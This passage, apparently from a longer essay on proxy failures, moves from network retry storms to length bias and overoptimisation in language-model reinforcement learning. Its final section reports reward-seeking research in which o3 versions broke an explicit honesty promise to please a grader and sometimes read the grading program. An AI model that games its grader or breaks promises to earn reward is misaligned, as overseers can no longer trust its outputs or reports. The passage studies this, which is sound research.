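The timeout is a better candidate for the failed proxy. A client cannot observe what has happened to its request, so it treats a late answer as a sign that the request or the answer is lost. Jacobson thought this sign fairly reliable on a network with well-set timers. During an overload, however, a late answer usually means that the request is still in the queue. Retrying then delays other answers too, which makes lateness an even less reliable sign of loss. This is close to Goodhart's original remark about regularities that collapse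 under pressure for control, even though no one is gaming anything. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure is mostly extremal.

Goodhart's law applies more directly to the people who design these systems. Brooker points out that a team that watches its daily error rate will conclude that more retries are better. Suppose one attempt in 100 fails at random. A single retry cuts the failures that users see to one in 10,000 and, on an ordinary day, adds only 1 per cent to the load. But it also doubles the load that an outage can create, and the daily figures don't show this until an outage happens. Brooker gives no data on how often teams make this mistake, though the survey's many retry storms suggest that it is not rare. The misleading measure here is the error rate, which is much closer than throughput to what users want.

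Competition between senders is a different problem. Nagle observed in 1985 that on a network with a single shared queue, a computer gets a larger share by sending more packets, but everyone loses when all the computers do this. Floyd worried that software companies would compete to sell a "faster TCP" (TCP is the standard set of rules for sending data reliably) until nobody held back. This resembles employees competing on a token leaderboard, except that a computer that sends more does get its owner's data through sooner. The harm falls on the others, as when too many farmers graze their animals on common land. Nagle proposed giving each sender its own queue and serving the queues in turn, so that extra packets would delay only the computer that sent them.

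The Soviet ministry could watch tonnage rise for years without seeing the waste, whereas users notice a retry storm within minutes. A better measure might have led the ministry to give different orders. Measuring goodput during a retry storm reveals the collapse but doesn't end it, because the clients keep retrying regardless of what the engineers see. AWS's engineers knew that customers could not start new machines, but they still needed almost two hours after the database recovered to begin the measures that worked.

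## Longer answers taken for better reasoning in language-model training

A client in a retry storm follows a fixed rule about when to resend a request, but an algorithm keeps adjusting a language model during training so that its answers earn higher scores. Answers have often grown longer during this process. In 2022 and 2023 researchers found that the programs they used to score answers tended to favour long ones. In 2025 many people took the growing length of a new kind of model's answers as a sign that it was learning to think. Other researchers later traced part of the growth to a quirk in the training formula.

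Answer length measures how much work a model does, because the model writes one token at a time. A token of padding takes as much computation to produce as a token of useful reasoning. Companies that ranked their staff by tokens chose that measure, but hardly anyone training language models set out to make answers longer.

### Two kinds of grader

A language model chooses each token according to probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make tokens from high-scoring answers more likely and those from low-scoring answers less likely. After thousands of rounds, any feature that tends to accompany high scores becomes common, whether or not it caused them.

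If a request has no single right answer, such as a request for advice, the grader is usually a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score R. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With equal scores, each answer has an even chance. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent.

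For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. They can use a simple rule that compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases, and awards 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such a rule is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it doesn't account for how the model reached the answer, so a correct answer earns the same point whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000.

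### Pushing a learned reward too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score very high. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

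They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers to a question and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the square root of a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They called this distance d. The gold score R rose at first and later fell, and these curves fitted it well:

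- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero by d = 10, although the proxy score keeps rising.

With those values, almost nobody would reach the peak, because a distance of 5 corresponds to choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 answers. The researchers went up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2.

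Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Developers can collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, doing this k times at equal intervals adds βd log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning.

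Regressional failure cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because it only makes that score rise more slowly than the proxy. The researchers mainly blame extremal failure. If the longer answer was the better one in every example a reward model learned from, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models give very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

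The gold model was only a stand-in for real people, and the experiment leaves out the mistakes they make. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar arrangement with newer models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the number of comparisons ranges from 600 to 300,000. The curve that fitted well depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number. This square root grows by only about 40 per cent over the whole range, so extra comparisons soon bring little further benefit.

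The fall also occurs outside such experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training two of its models, describes a run in which the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training, a form of early stopping.

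### How much of the gain was length

Developers had known for years that training with a reward model made answers longer, but they mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the improvement came from length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by online votes, and RLCD contains conversations with artificial preferences.

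Researchers sorted the answers into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens, and compared the scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the scores within groups hardly rose. They would have risen as much as the overall score if training had made answers better without making them longer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
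| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last two rows give the share of comparisons in which a panel of OpenAI models chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Training with this formula worked about as well as training with the reward model.

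Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won 48 per cent of the time. The model they had trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. They suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original model made the difference, because repetition would have incurred it and the model therefore had to reach the target length with more detailed answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 per cent.

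The judges may also have favoured longer answers, in which case the win rates exaggerate both kinds of improvement. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since a longer answer can contain more information. But on WebGPT, the normal reward produced answers about twice as long as the formula did, and its win rate was only two percentage points higher.

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop answers from getting longer during training. Answers still ended up longer than the original model's, and penalising length sometimes prevented the reward from rising at all. The problem lay mainly in the reward models. The one trained on WebGPT had mostly learned to score answers by length, and the correlation between the two was 0.72. Balancing the training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often removed the correlation, but the model's accuracy in predicting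 people's choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Using a rule to check answers avoids this particular problem, since length does not affect the score. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, giving points for right answers and for keeping to a set format. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

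The model's answers also grew steadily longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and one answer included a remark about "an aha moment" in the middle of its algebra. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growing length as an increase in "thinking time" and attributes it solely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

This reading was natural because accuracy and length rose together and nobody had rewarded length. But DeepSeek itself doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait" was fairly rare until about step 8,000 and became much more frequent afterward.

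The jump in accuracy suggests that the length limit had been cutting off the model's answers. An answer that hits the limit before reaching its conclusion scores nothing, however good the reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes a project whose performance improved each time it raised the limit, from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000.

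The "aha moments" are weaker evidence of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the base model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate.

### A penalty divided by length

Liu and colleagues also found a reason for answers to lengthen that is unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The standard version of the formula then divides this score by the answer's length and applies the result to every token.

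A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a penalty of 1/100, or 0.01, on each token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets 1/1,000, or 0.001. Training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly, so it tends to eliminate short wrong answers and leave long ones.

The correction, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides every answer by the same constant instead of by its own length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never got right. The numbers below are for a constant of 1,000.

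| Adjustment per token | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| GRPO, wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO, right answer | +0.0005 | +0.0005 |
| Dr. GRPO, wrong answer | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

The important change is that the two columns are now equal. The numbers in the last two rows are smaller, but developers can make up for this by taking larger training steps.

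The original formula makes right answers shorter and wrong ones longer, so it does not favour length in general. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a simpler training method that had the same bias. The model gave longer answers when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters separately with GRPO and with the corrected formula, Dr. GRPO. With both, the model's answers grew longer at first as its reward rose. After the reward levelled off, the answers kept growing only with GRPO. On test questions, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The early growth therefore seems somewhat connected to better results, but the later growth was largely an artefact of the GRPO formula.

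It is less clear how far this applies to R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not include the division by length, which Liu and colleagues took from the earlier paper that introduced GRPO. DeepSeek's model was also hundreds of times larger than theirs. The bias was widespread, though. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source training programs that used an older method, PPO. Its formula does not divide by length, but all five programs did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

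The correction has since become a common remedy. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training from November 2026, recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models' answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

### When more reasoning helps, and when it hurts

Removing the artefact doesn't settle whether longer reasoning is better. On hard problems it often is, as the experiments with higher length limits suggest. But length and accuracy don't always rise together. In *Rank-R1* (2025), models learned to rank documents by relevance, and their reward rose with no noticeable growth in length, which may be because the task needed little reasoning. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded a small model directly for longer answers about images. The answers grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

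More reasoning can even make answers worse, an effect researchers call *inverse scaling*. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit it. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason first, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer.

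The models' written reasoning shows how this happened. It mentioned the distracting details, raised the simple answer, and then returned to the details. Questions that resembled a famous puzzle were also difficult. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models began working on the birthday paradox, although the answer was one. OpenAI's o3 did better when the question contained more distractions, apparently because the distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

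In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted little. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They told the models how much to reason, and they also let each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On logic puzzles, the second method showed a much clearer decline in accuracy as reasoning grew longer. But a model that has made a mistake may write more because it is trying to correct it, so the length could be a result of the mistake and not its cause. The first method is therefore a better test of whether extra reasoning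 does harm, and its results on the puzzles were mixed. On the largest puzzles, which contained no distracting clues, o3 improved with more reasoning.

The harm also depended on the model and the task. When irrelevant computer code replaced the statements about probability, Claude Opus 4 again got worse with more reasoning, while o3 got better. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The results show that more reasoning can make answers worse, but they are weak evidence of how often newer models reason too much in ordinary use, because the models tested date from 2025 and the tasks are deliberately odd.

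### Rewarding shorter answers

Developers can also account for length in the reward. *RPO* (2026) tested this with a faster training method that works on partial chains of reasoning. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became more accurate with this method and a length-aware reward than with GRPO, but the method sometimes made them less accurate when the reward ignored length.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about sound. A penalty for overthinking raised its best accuracy from 76.5 to 77.1 per cent, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The gain is tiny, but using fewer tokens is useful in itself.

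These experiments used fairly small models or narrow tasks. Penalizing length too strongly would teach a model to give up on problems that need a long solution, just as a low length limit cuts off sound reasoning before it reaches the answer. Dr. GRPO is safer in this respect because it removes an accidental incentive without adding a new one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model already used fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, though it still sometimes overthought the easy ones.

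### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can develop a length bias without knowing anything about the grader, because training makes long answers more common if they happen to score well. A more capable model may also learn about the grader and adapt its answers to whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they want for its own sake.

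Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research tested whether a model was reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what the model had learned about its grader by making two copies and training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference when they wrote code, the model was reward-seeking, at least on such tasks.

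The documents had to mention both parties because, in early trials, a model that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the others wanted the same. Stating the preferences in the question would not have worked well, because capable models may recognise this as a test. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

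They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones. Tests that set users, leadership and a fictitious European law against one another showed little change. In a further test, which went beyond style, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

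| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 16 | 78 |

The later version had broken its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became much more honest when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted it to complete the task.

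These were intermediate versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues also could not rule out that other differences between the documents had influenced the models. But newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity distinguished between training tasks that were easy and hard to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the part of this activity that represented the grader, the model earned less reward, so it had been using information about the grader.

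In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy, an adversarial failure that its own models were too weak to produce. Versions of o3 looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading the grading program is much closer to adversarial failure than a bias towards long answers is.

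Reward-seeking may also become more common as training becomes more varied. Suppose a model practises 10,000 times on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward about 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn one every time. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

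In December 2026 Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a paper on why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. If variety in training does favour reward-seeking, developers face a trade-off, because they usually add variety to stop a model from relying on a narrow shortcut such as length.
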